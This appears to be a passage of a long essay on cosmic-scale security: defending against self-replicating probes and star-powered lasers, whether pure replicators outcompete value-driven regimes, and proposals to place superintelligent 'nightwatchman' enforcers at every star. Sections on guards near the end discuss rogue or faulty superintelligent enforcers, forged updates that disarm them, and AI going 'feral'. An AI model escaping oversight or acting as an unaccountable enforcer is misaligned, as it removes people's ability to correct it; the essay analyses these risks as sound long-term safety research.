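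### What a prepared defender would do

Wiblin first advises defenders to stop living around stars, and instead to draw out the stars' hydrogen and distribute it to billions of habitats. The habitats would burn the hydrogen in fusion reactors and keep changing their orbits at random. Wiblin quotes Millidge as saying that attacking such a civilisation would be "like trying to punch holes in a fog."

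The defender would also build enormous telescopes, send sentinel probes far outside its galaxy, and spread thin clouds of dust along the likely routes of attack. A fast projectile that hit the dust would light up and perhaps break. The defender would hide enough weapons to strike back after a surprise attack, and would hunt down any enemy replicators that got through.

These precautions would be a heavy burden on a regime that had never met an enemy and might never need them. Taking the Sun apart would use all the energy it gives off over tens of millions of years. Millidge also accepts that a scattered civilisation would think more slowly, because messages between its computers would have to travel further.

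### Replicators that slip in

Invasion fleets look like the attacker's worst option. They have to point their exhaust at the defenders to brake, which would reveal their approach. Wiblin compares the exhaust to a beacon that would shine for thousands of years. The fleet would then have to fight a whole galaxy's industry with only what it had brought.

A replicator avoids most of these handicaps because it can build its army after it arrives. Its arrival would also be much harder to see. If Armstrong and Sandberg's 5 kg antimatter probe slowed from 0.99*c* at 1 *g*, its engine would release about 15 gigawatts on average. If that came out as visible light in all directions, a telescope with a one-square-metre mirror six light years away would catch about one photon every 12 days. The exhaust would point forwards, so the engine might look a thousand times brighter, but the telescope would still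 catch only about one photon every quarter of an hour. Telescopes many kilometres wide could see it if they were watching the right patch of sky.

The probes also take so little energy to launch that an attacker could send enough for some to land even if nearly all were destroyed. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, 2.3 hours of one star's output launches about 160 billion of them. If an attacker sent them all to the Milky Way, there would be about one for every star, by the lower estimates of its star count. If the defenders destroyed all but one in a million, 160,000 would land. Even if they missed only one in a trillion on average, there would be a 15% chance that at least one got through.

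This undermines the economic argument for peace. Millidge and Wiblin conclude that the attacker in a war between galaxies would use up more than it could win. That is plausible for a bombardment lasting millions of years. But 2.3 hours of one star's output is negligible to a civilisation that owns a galaxy, so even a tiny chance of gaining a second galaxy would justify losing it, unless the civilisation feared retaliation.

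Once a replicator has landed, distance is no longer a disadvantage. It can use local metal and sunlight, and it can see what nearby defenders are doing now rather than what they were doing millions of years ago. If it started at 30 grams and doubled its mass every month, it would reach a million tons in about three years.

A replicator that lands is still far from winning. It needs rock or ice that nobody is watching, and a defender who had fully settled the galaxy would have left little of either. Mining and building also give off heat that could reveal the replicator, and the defender's factories are close by. If guards inspected every asteroid and comet once a year, a colony that doubled monthly would weigh at most about 120 kg when they found it.

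The predator-prey equations that Chen and colleagues used for mutant probes give a rough idea of how many guards this would take. Applied here, they imply that infiltrators decline once the number of guards exceeds the infiltrators' growth rate divided by the rate at which each guard destroys any particular infiltrator. Infiltrators that double every month have a growth rate of 8.3 a year. If each guard has a 10% chance per year of finding and destroying any particular infiltrator in its star system, the regime needs more than 83 guards there. For 100 billion stars, that comes to about 8 trillion guards. At one ton each, they would weigh as much as an asteroid 20 km across. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that infiltrators don't fight back, but they suggest that a mature regime could easily guard every star.

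Predators that starve without prey, like those in Forgan's simulation, would make poor guards. A regime should supply its guards from ordinary resources and keep them at full strength even if they haven't found an infiltrator for a million years.

The guards also need to be in place before infiltrators arrive. Wiley points out that in an infinite space, predators can never overtake infiltrators that started earlier and are spreading from star to star at top speed. A galaxy is finite, and guards stationed ahead of the infiltrators would not have to chase them. But a regime that held only a tenth of its galaxy would have no guards in the rest, and a replicator that landed there could build an industry larger than the regime's own.

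Defences against lasers conflict to some extent with defences against replicators. Scattering billions of habitats through empty space protects them from lasers but gives the guards far more places to watch. Each habitat also holds refined metal and fuel that an infiltrator could use if it overpowered the crew.

### Lasers that replicators build

*Destroy all life in the galaxy with this one weird trick*, by the journalist Ryan Cooper, retells the science-fiction writer Charlie Stross's account of what a replicator could do if it had a star to itself. The probe takes apart the star's planets and turns them into a cloud of solar-powered computers. The cloud searches nearby stars for signs of life, such as oxygen or radio signals, and fires a laser powered by the whole star at any inhabited planet it finds. A civilisation that built just one such probe could keep the galaxy sterile until the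 stars went out.

Cooper says the laser could destroy an Earth-sized planet in less than an hour, but blowing the Earth apart would take nearly a week even with the Sun's whole output. At that power, boiling away the oceans would take about ten seconds.

Such a laser is much easier to aim than one in Andromeda. The last column of the table covers the case where a habitat has changed its speed by one kilometre per second and the attacker spreads the output of one Sun-like star over everywhere the habitat could be.

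| Distance to target | Mirror needed for a 300 km spot | Age of the attacker's information when the beam arrives | Brightness at the habitat, compared with sunlight on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million light years | 96 million km | 5 million years | Practically zero |
| 1,000 light years | 38,000 km | 2,000 years | 1/44,000 |
| 100 light years | 3,800 km | 200 years | 1/440 |
| 10 light years | 380 km | 20 years | About a fifth |

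Moving habitats could survive even at ten light years unless many stars fired at them together, but planets could not survive at any of these distances. Stross's probes would therefore be deadly to civilisations that stayed on planets, but much less so to those that lived in moving habitats, as Millidge recommends.

The probe would also need time to build its laser. If this took 31 years, as dismantling Mercury does in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, guards within about ten light years could see the work begin and hit the laser with projectiles travelling at half the speed of light before it was finished. They would be wise to be closer, because even a laser with 1% of the star's output could boil the Earth's oceans in about 16 minutes.

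### Replicators that redesign themselves

*Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (Stone, 2025) argued that attackers would win, because a self-replicating probe could observe its enemy's defences and redesign itself to defeat them, using weapons as powerful as interstellar lasers. Stone could not conceive of any defence against this, but acknowledged holding a minority view. The essay also argued that destructive power has always outgrown protection, citing the example of nuclear weapons, which could destroy within an hour any of the countries that took thousands of years to create.

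This is a good argument against relying on any fixed defence, such as a dust cloud or a guard that never changes its methods. But the defender can redesign its weapons too, and it starts with far more industry. A commenter on Stone's essay replied that all technologically mature civilisations would know much the same physics, so outsiders would have no important technical lead. If that is right, redesign stops helping once a weapon is as good as physics allows. A probe could still learn where the guards were and how they behaved, but only if it survived long enough or had companions watching from a safe distance.

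Stone later came round to the view that basic physics favours defenders, but still worried about replicators released in uninhabited space, where they could grow powerful before anyone stopped them. The same exception applies to Millidge's argument, because guards can't protect a place they haven't reached.

### Retaliation

Since small replicators take so little energy to send, a defender may have to deter attackers with the threat of retaliation. Korhonen compares this to the Cold War. To avoid retaliation, an attacker must identify all the victim's vital sites, hit them hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to strike back, and avoid provoking a third civilisation. If it is 95% sure of each, it still faces an 18.5% chance of retaliation. At 90%, the chance is 34%.

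Even a few survivors of an attack could eventually become dangerous. Five thousand people whose numbers grew by 1% a year would become seven billion in about 1,400 years (Korhonen gives roughly half that, which would require 2% growth). The attacker's information would also be old. If a million civilisations were spread evenly through the Milky Way, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart on average. Light from the target and the attack itself would each take at least 200 years to cross that distance, so the information would be at least 400 years out of date when the attack arrived.

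But the victim has to know whom to punish. On Earth, investigators can trace a nuclear bomb by its isotopes. *Colder Wars* argues that an interstellar attacker could avoid being traced by throwing objects from the victim's own Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune. Chemical analysis would show only that the weapon came from the victim's system. Replicators are well suited to such an attack because they build everything from local materials. However, guards who captured one intact might learn something from its design.

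Some attackers can't be deterred, such as a replicator that has no home to strike because its makers died out a billion years ago. Wiblin also makes an exception for attackers who value another civilisation's destruction for its own sake, but suggests that other civilisations might see the war and intervene.

### Why a young regime is the weak case

Millidge's argument assumes the two sides are equally powerful. An attacker with a thousand galaxies could vaporise a kilometre and a half of ice in a billion years, instead of a metre and a half. The argument also assumes known physics is roughly complete. Faster-than-light travel or wormholes would remove the light lag that protects moving habitats. Nobody knows how to achieve either, but a regime could not rule out that an older civilisation had done so.

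A young regime would not even meet the assumption that the defender is prepared. It would occupy the planets of one star and perhaps a Dyson swarm, all on predictable orbits. It would have no outposts light years away, no guards at other stars, and no colonies that could retaliate if it fell. Korhonen estimates that a telescope like Hubble might detect a large probe heading for Earth at 12% of the speed of light only 12 to 24 hours before impact.

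A replicator that reached the Kuiper Belt would have plenty of material. *Colder Wars* cites an estimate of about 70,000 bodies there more than 100 km across. An attacker could send one the size of Halley's Comet towards the Earth, and at 40 km per second it would strike with roughly 7,000 times the energy of the world's nuclear arsenal. The fall would take about 46 years, which should give a regime that tracked every large object enough time to respond. The defenders could also cool their lasers with the Earth's oceans and protect them under kilometres of rock. But the attacker could dig lasers into the comet, and *Colder Wars* points out that the defenders would have to defeat these outright before impact, since a stalemate would let the comet through.

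Wiblin thinks humanity could almost certainly place backups on random orbits around the solar system within 1,000 years, and considers an attack before then very unlikely because none has come in the past billion years. Light lag also means that an attack arriving soon from far away could not be a reaction to humanity. If a beam from Andromeda arrived this century, whoever fired it would have seen Earth as it was five million years ago, before humans existed.

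Random orbits would help much less against a replicator already in the solar system, since its information about them would be only hours or days old. A young regime would do better against that threat by guarding its asteroids and comets, which it could do millions of years before it finished taking its star apart.

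## Whether a regime with other goals can compete with pure replicators

Guards, telescopes and distant outposts all use resources that a regime might rather spend on its inhabitants. A pure replicator, which pursues nothing except its own survival and spread, never has to make that choice. Some writers fear that it would therefore win in the end. Their argument has four steps:

1. Matter and energy are limited, so whatever a regime spends on art, comfort or justice it cannot spend on defence or expansion.
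2. A pure replicator spends everything on defence and expansion, so it grows slightly faster or fights slightly better.
3. Over millions or billions of years, a slight advantage becomes an overwhelming one.
4. A regime that meets pure replicators must therefore either lose to them or become a pure replicator itself.

Resources are limited, but giving up all other goals doesn't always make a replicator faster or stronger, and a slight advantage doesn't always grow.

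### Selection at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson worked out how a slight advantage could become overwhelming. He imagined colonists who settle a star, build an economy there, and then launch "seeds" towards other stars. Their values vary, each colony acts on its own, and nobody enforces property rights, so every star goes to whoever lands first.

Suppose a colony grows for *s* years and then sends its seeds a distance *x* at speed *v*. The frontier advances at an average speed of

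*x*/(*s* + *x*/*v*)

and each colony founds, on average,

*R*/(*C* × *A*)

new colonies. Here *R* is what the colony has built up by the time it launches, *C* is the cost of a seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip.

If each colony at the frontier founds more than one successor, some can launch a little sooner or fly a little further and still replace themselves. Their descendants pull ahead and take the next stars. This continues until the colonists have turned their entire surplus into speed, when each colony founds only one successor on average and the frontier moves as fast as it can without dying out.

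A lineage that diverts resources from replication falls behind those that don't. Suppose each colony builds for 30 years, doubling its resources every year, and its seeds then fly ten light years at half the speed of light. Each hop takes 50 years. A lineage that sets aside 1% of its resources for other purposes needs about five extra days to gather enough for the same launch. After 10,000 hops, enough to cross the Galaxy, it is 145 years late, and its rivals already hold the stars it was heading for. Hanson's essay *The Great Filter* similarly argues that others come to outnumber colonists who travel too slowly or linger too long.

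The winners would be very tough as well as fast. If only one ordinary seed in a trillion survives a trip, halving the danger per light year lets one in a million survive. Colonists would therefore use up to a million times as many resources to make the tougher seed.

Selection is weaker behind the frontier, where most of the settled universe would eventually be. In Hanson's model, later generations stay longer at each star and gain less from being near the edge. In March 1998 the computer engineer Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between competing regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay that way for long, but said somebody would have to work out a model to find out.

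### How a singleton could stop the race

The colonists in this model burn through their resources because nobody can make them stop. Hanson (2008) later wrote that whether our descendants ravage their environment or preserve it depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Bostrom cites the 1998 model as one reason to want a singleton, which could prevent the race by deciding who may settle where.

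A singleton could also change the fitness function, which determines how many descendants each kind of agent leaves. If pure replicators left 1% more descendants than other agents, a tax on expansion could cancel their advantage. *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom's companion paper, argues that uncontrolled evolution might gradually eliminate everything people care about, and that under some conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent this.

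*The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, supports the idea that planners can direct selection. Intelligent agents with foresight can favour docility and obedience when they choose which AI systems to copy, much as dog breeders did. The paper accepts that AI systems could be a grave danger if they "went feral" and reproduced without supervision.

A regime that controlled its home system would therefore have little to fear from competition among its own settlers, as long as every ship carried its rules and kept them. It would also have a good chance of overtaking anyone who left without permission. In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg (2018) considers two groups that start from the same place with the same technology, but one has more energy. That group can send probes to all the same targets and get them there first, if it learns of the other group's launch in time and the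 other group's probes are not already going as fast as probes can.

But a singleton cannot tax aliens outside its control. Hanson wrote in 2003 that "short of a unified control over the universe" nobody can take over evolution in the long run. If he is right, a regime can protect its other goals from its own inhabitants but not from alien replicators spreading towards it.

### Whether to give up other goals in advance

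In *Handicapped Superintelligence*, Tim Tyler accepts that a single powerful agent could direct evolution within its own territory and keep almost any goal it liked. But it might one day meet aliens that had kept closer to the goals natural selection favours. Tyler expects that one side would eventually displace the other, and that almost any goal besides survival and spread would be a competitive weakness. He is particularly worried about making a superintelligence dependent on humans, who are poorly suited to space travel. His example is the second *Superman* film, in which a villain notices that Superman cares about people and attacks him through them.

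Caring about people would use hardly any of a regime's resources. Humanity now uses energy equal to about one 20-trillionth of the Sun's output, and all the sunlight that reaches the Earth is less than one two-billionth of that output. A more serious problem is that an enemy could threaten the regime's people to make it surrender, a tactic that would not work against a pure replicator. If the people lived on a planet, they could not dodge an attack.

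Tyler does not want anyone to build machines that are indifferent to humans, and thinks builders would be wise to make their machines obey the law. He has described the choice as giving up a few of the things we value now or risking the loss of many more later, and has called the size of that risk a tricky question. He thinks natural selection has already brought human values fairly close to the ones that help anything survive. He expects the prospect of meeting unknown aliens to be the strongest pressure on civilisations to adopt those values fully.

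Carl Shulman, who later contributed to *AGI and Lock-in*, argued to Tyler that if natural selection favours pure survival machines, there is no important difference between the alien machines that might invade and the ones humanity would have built to stop them. He asked why anyone should bring about in advance the outcome they fear. Shulman thought it better to pursue whatever seems good on reflection, and to invest in expansion and defence as far as that helps. A modestly higher risk of destruction may be worth accepting if it lets a civilisation achieve far more of what it wants.

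Suppose a regime that keeps all its goals has an 80% chance of surviving, and one that gives up 5% of what it values has a 90% chance. The concession is worthwhile, because 95% of 90% is 85.5%, which is more than 80%. But if the regime gives up everything it values, even certain survival is worth nothing to it. Shulman's question is therefore a decisive objection to becoming a pure replicator, but not to Tyler's milder suggestion of giving up a few things. Even a regime that was sure to lose eventually would do better to keep its goals, since it might have millions of years to pursue them first.

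### Spreading first and enjoying the proceeds later

In 2012 Shulman made a stronger argument, that a regime hardly needs to sacrifice anything to compete. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that begin to spread at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy, interesting lives, while the Locusts want only to spread as fast as possible. The Eudaimonians can do exactly what the Locusts do until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can, and create those happy lives afterwards.

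Their only extra burden is the instruction to do so. Any such probe needs an AI, star charts and an enormous technical library, so the instruction might add only a billionth to its stored data. Most of the probe's mass is engine, fuel and machinery, so Shulman supposed the instruction might slow it by only a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four days' travel. Random differences in dust and in the distances between stars would matter far more. The probes could carry a simple order to obey later messages from home, although an enemy might then try to forge those messages.

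Hanson agreed that colonists could do this if they were patient enough to compete first, but thought it would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. The reply is convincing if machines can keep their goals for as long as Forethought expects.

Patience can also help win the race. In Hanson's own model, if the danger per light year is constant, colonists at the frontier wait to launch until their economies have begun to slow down. Sandberg gives an example in which one group uses 80% of a solar system's resources to send probes directly to a target 200 light years away, travelling at 0.83*c* and arriving after about 240 years. A poorer group's probes can reach only 0.55*c*, so the direct trip would take about 360 years. If the group first settles nearby stars and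 uses their resources for a faster launch, it can reach the target in 214 years.

Extra spending on speed also stops helping at some point, because dust, radiation and heat limit how fast any probe can go. Once both sides reach that limit, a pure replicator cannot go faster by giving up everything else, but it could still launch more probes to improve its chances. If each side's chance of winning a target were proportional to its spending, a regime that spent 90% as much as its rival would win about 47% of the targets instead of half.

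### When a small handicap compounds

Even a handicap far bigger than a trillionth does little harm if nobody else is competing for the same space. A frontier moving at 0.98*c* instead of 0.99*c* falls 10 million light years behind in a billion years. Volume depends on the cube of distance, so the slower frontier still fills (0.98/0.99)³, or about 97%, of the volume the faster one would have filled.

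A rival makes the handicap much more serious, because the faster side can go round the slower one and surround it. Suppose the two start at the same time, a distance *D* apart, and the slower one moves at a fraction *k* of the other's speed. The slower one then gets first to everything inside a sphere of radius

*kD*/(1 − *k*²)

and to nothing outside it. By Sandberg's figures, the limit of reachable space is about 15 billion light years, even at the speed of light. If the sphere is much larger than that, the faster side runs out of reachable space before it can surround the slower one.

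| Distance between starting points | Speed of the slower side | Radius of the sphere | Slower side's share of the space within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 light years | 0.98*c* against 0.99*c* | 490 light years | Practically none |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 0.98*c* against 0.99*c* | 120 million light years | Less than a millionth |
| 1 billion light years | 0.98*c* against 0.99*c* | 49 billion light years | About 44% |
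| 10 light years | One trillionth slower | 5 trillion light years | 49.9% |

Shulman's argument therefore depends on the handicap being tiny when the rivals start close together. A regime whose probes were 1% slower would lose almost everything to a pure replicator from a nearby star, but much less to one that started a billion light years away.

The regime could, however, lose the race for empty space without being overthrown. In the Andromeda example, it would still hold a few thousand galaxies, far more than it would need to survive. It would be in danger only if the replicators could take space it already occupied.

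The replicators might not need to conquer the regime's space if the regime had to keep replacing worn-out machines and anyone could claim the vacant sites. Suppose each side starts with half the sites, and the regime leaves 0.01% fewer successors than the replicators in each generation. After 100,000 generations, or ten million years at one generation a century, the regime would hold only about one site in 22,000. It would lose no sites if it could keep outsiders away from them.

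How much of its resources a regime could use for other goals would depend on the offence–defence balance. Suppose a replicator with equal resources uses all of them for attack. If each unit of defence can hold off 100 units of attack, the regime needs 1% of its resources for defence and has 99% left for whatever it values. If it needs one unit of defence for each unit of attack, it has nothing left and must behave like a pure replicator for as long as the threat lasts.

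Hanson's and Sandberg's models largely leave this problem out. Hanson ignores differences in the resources needed to defend a star. Sandberg assumes that nobody will invade settled territory, because the owners could destroy its resources rather than surrender them, and the invader would then have used up its own resources and gained nothing. Like the threat of retaliation, the threat to destroy resources would deter only some attackers.

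The need for defence could also force a regime to use its resources too soon. The universe is getting colder, and a colder computer can do more with the same energy, so a patient regime might save most of its energy for trillions of years. Sandberg cites an estimate that using resources too early could reduce what a regime achieves with them by a factor of 10³⁰. Shulman accepted that defence might interfere with such long-term plans, but pointed out that a civilisation could at least use its resources quickly for computing. It would get something it valued before anyone could take the resources, though only a tiny fraction of what it could have had by waiting.

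## Keeping guard across a galaxy

Settling other stars would give a regime more resources for defence and more places to recover from. *Space settlement and the time of perils*, which challenges Thorstad's doubts about this, argues that humanity, like other species, is more likely to survive if it is spread widely. But every new settlement is also another place where somebody might build a replicator that threatens the rest.

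Ord gave a simple example in a comment on *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. Suppose each planet has a 10% chance per century of ruining itself and a one in a million chance of starting a disaster that ruins every planet. Survivors can resettle lost planets, so local disasters end the civilisation only if they strike every planet in the same century. With *N* planets, the chance of losing everything in a century is

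1 − (1 − 0.1ᴺ) × (1 − 10⁻⁶)ᴺ

| Planets | Chance of losing everything in a century |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1% |
| 6 | 7 in a million |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1 million | 63% |

In Ord's example, which uses arbitrary figures, the risk is lowest with six planets, and 100,000 planets are about as dangerous as one. But the risk will eventually rise with the number of planets whenever each one adds its own chance of a disaster that spreads.

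### Stone's argument from accumulated risk

Ord was responding to Jordan Stone, who argued in June 2025 that interstellar travel would probably doom the long-term future. (By "probably", Stone meant a chance of just over 50%.) The argument has four steps:

1. Some disasters could spread through a civilisation of any size.
2. Settlements around different stars will act independently, and many will be able to start such a disaster.
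3. Even a tiny chance becomes a near certainty if enough settlements run it for long enough.
4. A civilisation that spreads without a way to prevent all these disasters will therefore eventually suffer one.

Stone listed ten candidates and guessed the probability that each was possible and the probability that it could end a galactic civilisation if somebody started it. The guesses were 100% and 75% for self-replicating machines, and 50% and 100% for vacuum decay. Stone thought the most likely motive would be a wish to end suffering on an enormous scale, but the argument works for any motive.

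If 100 billion star systems each last a billion years, they accumulate 10²⁰ years of risk in total. For a 90% chance that none of them ever releases a dangerous replicator, the hazard in each system must average about 10⁻²¹ a year. At that rate, the average time to a first release in a single system would be about 70 billion times the present age of the universe. A hazard of 10⁻¹⁰ a year would give a regime in one system a 90% chance of lasting a billion years, but across the Galaxy it would produce about ten releases a year.

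Stone's 75% is the estimated chance that replicators are capable of ending a galactic civilisation at all, so repetition does not affect it in the same way. If they are not capable, the civilisation could survive any number of releases. On Stone's estimates, the chance that replicators end it therefore cannot exceed 75%, however many systems people settle.

### Whether the risks really multiply

Several replies to Stone's essay questioned whether star systems would be independent. Suppose every system runs the same AI under the same rules, and there is a 1% chance that the design has a flaw that is bound to cause a release. The Galaxy has a 99% chance of avoiding a release from such a flaw, whether it contains ten settled systems or 100 billion. If 100 billion systems each had a separate design with an independent 1% chance of such a flaw, about a billion would be flawed.

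Using one design would not remove all the independent risk, because circumstances differ from place to place. A flaw that appears only in a very rare situation might never matter in one system, but 100 billion systems would give it 100 billion chances to appear.

Hardware would also fail at random, but redundancy greatly reduces this risk. If each system has three independent guards, and each guard has a one in ten million chance of failing in a given year, the probability that all three fail in the same year is 10⁻²¹. The required figure is therefore less implausible than it looks. It is harder to prevent anything that could disable all three guards at once.

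The hazard could also fall over time. If it fell so steeply that half of each system's lifetime risk came in the first thousand years, it could start at about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. A long record of safety would also suggest that the hazard had been low all along, which Michael St Jules compared to a long run of heads from a coin that might have two heads. Stone replied that a civilisation could not distinguish a coin that always lands heads from one that does so 99.9999999% of the time. That is true, but Ord had already pointed out that only the real probability has to be tiny, so a galaxy can be safe even if nobody in it can prove it.

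Ord also suggested making most settlements incapable of starting a spreading disaster. Some might contain only machines that harvest energy. Others might house people living with simple technology, or in virtual worlds with no way to affect anything outside. If only one system in a million could build a dangerous replicator, each of those systems could have a hazard of 10⁻¹⁵ a year instead of 10⁻²¹.

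Ord argues that adding people to one star system need not increase the danger as much as adding more independent systems, because a good government can restrain its most reckless citizen, but nobody is there to restrain the most reckless of the independent systems.

### Whether a release would bring everything down

Lukas Finnveden, lead author of *AGI and Lock-in*, doubted that replicators would end a galactic civilisation. In reply to Stone, he noted that the laser-armed probes in Stross's story, which the essay quotes, kill civilisations before they have advanced technology. He thought a more advanced civilisation could probably find and destroy whatever the replicators were building before it became too dangerous.

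Another reply agreed that replicating probes can be defended against, and added that a civilisation with even one Dyson swarm would be almost invulnerable unless current physics is badly wrong. The second claim is too strong, because a swarm on predictable orbits is an easy target for distant lasers. But guards at every star could greatly reduce the danger. If they contained all but one in a billion releases, a release hazard as high as 10⁻¹² a year in each system would be tolerable. This would again require guards without a shared weakness.

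Jelle Donders suggested that settlers could outrun a disaster. If two expeditions leave in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light, the distance between them grows at nearly twice that speed, so perhaps nothing that happens to one can ever reach the other. Dan Keys pointed out that speeds do not simply add up in relativity. Two ships that leave home in opposite directions at 0.7*c* recede from each other at about 0.94*c*, so a light signal from one can still catch the other. The expansion of space would eventually put them out of each other's reach, but Keys quoted an estimate that this would take about 20 billion years.

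Replicators are slower than light, so settlers travelling at the highest possible speed could stay ahead of them. But the settlers could not settle anywhere for long, and this would not help within the Milky Way, because its stars are not flying apart.

The simplest suggestion was to send AI monitors with every expedition to enforce the law. People had already argued fiercely about whether any law could work across such distances.

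### Torres and Ćirković on a divided galaxy

Phil Torres argued in the *Nautilus* magazine essay *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018) that spreading through space could make human extinction more likely. Settlers on different worlds would evolve, redesign their bodies and minds, and develop their own languages and religions, until they could hardly understand one another. Neighbours who don't trust each other tend to arm themselves, and each may mistake the other's defences for preparations to attack. This security dilemma can lead to war even if both sides want peace.

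On Earth, a government can break the cycle by policing everybody. Torres thought no government could do this across interstellar distances, because help would arrive too late. Earth would hear of trouble at the star Gliese 581 about 20 years late, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 82 years to get there. Torres thought deterrence would fail too, because a victim might never discover which of billions of civilisations had attacked it. In the academic paper behind the essay, quoted in *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), Torres called every second of delay in colonising space "immensely desirable."

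The astronomer Milan Ćirković (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, rejected nearly all of this. He argued that:

- aggression is a product of biological evolution, which advanced civilisations will leave behind;
- defenders have an overwhelming advantage, and attackers could always take one of the Galaxy's billions of undefended stars instead;
- delays of minutes or hours within the Solar System are trivial, and delays of years or decades between nearby stars are no worse than those in ancient empires;
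- people will diversify on Earth as well, where enemies are much closer together;
- if humanity stays at home, it leaves the rest of the Galaxy to any aliens who don't.

Ćirković's first argument conflicts with another passage in the same paper, where he expects a machine that values making spaceships to defeat one that values making paperclips, and to fill the universe with its descendants and values. That is natural selection, and it could also favour aggression.

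Defenders do have an advantage against fleets, but Ćirković himself expects fanatics to find it easier to spread their ideas through signals, packages of matter and self-reproducing software than through conquest. His point about distance is stronger. A regime confined to a few dozen nearby stars could exchange messages within a human lifetime, but messages across a regime that filled the Galaxy would take far longer.

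Ćirković also objects that the argument that diversity leads to war would justify suppressing diversity on Earth by force. He blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity, and suggests that every realistic singleton might be morally repugnant for the same reason. Putting an enforcer in every star system would answer Torres's complaint that the police arrive too late, but it would make Ćirković's objection more serious.

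### Guards that act without orders

Stone set out six requirements for a governing system that could prevent every spreading disaster. It must:

- travel ahead of the settlers, or at least with them;
- be impossible to overthrow, manipulate or avoid;
- know every way to cause such a disaster;
- observe any activity that might lead to one;
- have the power to stop anybody from starting one;
- recognise emerging alien civilisations, and join or work with them.

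Stone remarked that a system with so much knowledge and power would resemble God, and that people might have to build a superintelligence before they settled other stars.

A regime worried only about replicators could manage with a slightly weaker guard. Its guards could detect replicators without knowing every possible design, because any growing population of them consumes matter and gives off heat. They might also be able to contain a release they had failed to prevent, which would be impossible with vacuum decay.

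They could not wait for instructions, because a message takes up to 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way and more than four years to reach even the nearest star. At the monthly doubling assumed earlier, a 30-gram replicator and its copies would, with enough material, weigh tens of billions of tons before a call for help reached that star.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes that every probe leaving the Solar System carry a superintelligent enforcer. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which only enforces contracts and protects property and security. The AI Futures Project, which writes detailed scenarios about the future of AI, had mentioned the idea in a supplement to its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*.

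Each nightwatchman would stay more powerful than everyone else in its system combined. It would watch the growth of industry and the creation of new superintelligences, and stop anyone from building weapons that threatened other systems. It would let a probe leave only if the probe carried another nightwatchman. Every settlement would then have a nightwatchman, unless somebody sent out a probe unnoticed.

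The nightwatchmen would also form a population of replicators, with a new copy at every star. The digital checks described earlier could keep their instructions accurate. But a faulty nightwatchman would be far more dangerous than a faulty mining machine, because its designers would have made sure nobody in its star system could defeat it.

### Keeping the guards in agreement

The guards would need to learn about new dangers. A warning sent promptly would arrive before the replicators it described, because it would travel at the speed of light.

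Changing the rules would take much longer. Forethought suggests that everyone might vote on new prohibitions. If the regime called a vote from the centre of the Galaxy, the question, the ballots and the result would each take about 50,000 years to travel between the centre and the edge, or about 150,000 years in all. Guards in different places would enforce different versions of the law most of the time. Anyone who forged an update, or captured the authority that issued updates, might also be able to disarm guards everywhere.

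*Far Coordination*, an online essay, suggests reducing the need for messages. Before a colony ship leaves, the parent civilisation freezes its system of government, gives the colony an identical one, and fills the key positions with exact copies of its own decision makers. The copies start with the same values and ways of deciding, so they should make similar choices. But their experiences will differ, and Vaid's experiments show how much an AI agent's behaviour can change with what it sees, even when its internal settings stay the same.

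The reply describing probes as defensible also included a proposal for acausal trade, in which two parties too far apart to talk each predict what the other wants and cooperate on that basis. Stone doubted that a civilisation could safely rely on it. It might help two well-meaning guards agree, but it would not restrain someone with no interest in the bargain.

Forethought also recognises the problem of deciding how similar the guards should be. If each design has a 1% chance of containing a fatal flaw and every system uses the same design, there is a 1% chance that every system is flawed. With ten independent designs, the chance that all ten are flawed is practically zero, but the chance that at least one is flawed rises to almost 10%.

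Using one design everywhere is better than using ten if a single rogue system could destroy everybody, as with vacuum decay, but ten are better if the other systems could contain whatever it released. Putting several different designs in every system would be safer still, for the same reason that several different shields are safer on one planet.

### Ways to make the Galaxy less vulnerable

In February 2026, Stone published a follow-up, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*. Stone thought it 20% to 70% likely, depending on the day, that disasters able to destroy a galactic civilisation are possible. Stone argued that they become inevitable only if the civilisation contains actors who are powerful, numerous and divergent from one another, and that removing any one of these conditions would greatly reduce the danger.

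| Condition to remove | How a regime might do it | How well it would work against replicators |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Limit everyone to fewer resources than a disaster requires | Badly, because a replicator might start at 30 grams |
| Divergence | Give every system the same AI and send it updates | Well against rogue systems, but a shared flaw would affect all of them |
| Abundance | Stay at home, send only machines to gather resources, or house people in virtual worlds | Well against releases by settlers, but the machines might fail, and a regime that stayed at home would leave the other stars unguarded |

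Stone accepts that a limit on resources would work only against disasters that need a great deal of energy, as vacuum decay might. Advanced civilisations might also naturally come to agree on what is right, or at least on not destroying one another, which would remove much of the danger without any enforcement. A regime would be unwise to depend on this, since one exception might be enough to cause a disaster.

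If aliens exist, the cautious options look worse. A regime that stayed small could not stop them from releasing replicators and might be too weak to resist any that arrived. Stone declined to choose a plan, and expected that any plan made today would be very bad and that a superintelligence would replace it.

### The price in liberty

Forethought thinks a nightwatchman might have to monitor every large industrial site in its system. That might be enough to stop anyone from launching a fast probe, because a launch needs a lot of energy, but it would not be enough to stop a replicator that someone could build in a small laboratory. Guarding against those would require something closer to the planetary surveillance described earlier, in every inhabited system, for as long as the danger lasted.

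One reply to Stone's essay proposed a gentler arrangement. The monitoring system would have no weapons and would instantly delete everything irrelevant, but it would alert others when it detected a threat. Stone doubted that the others could respond in time. They could if they were in the same star system, as the separate inspectors and destroyers of a planetary shield would be.

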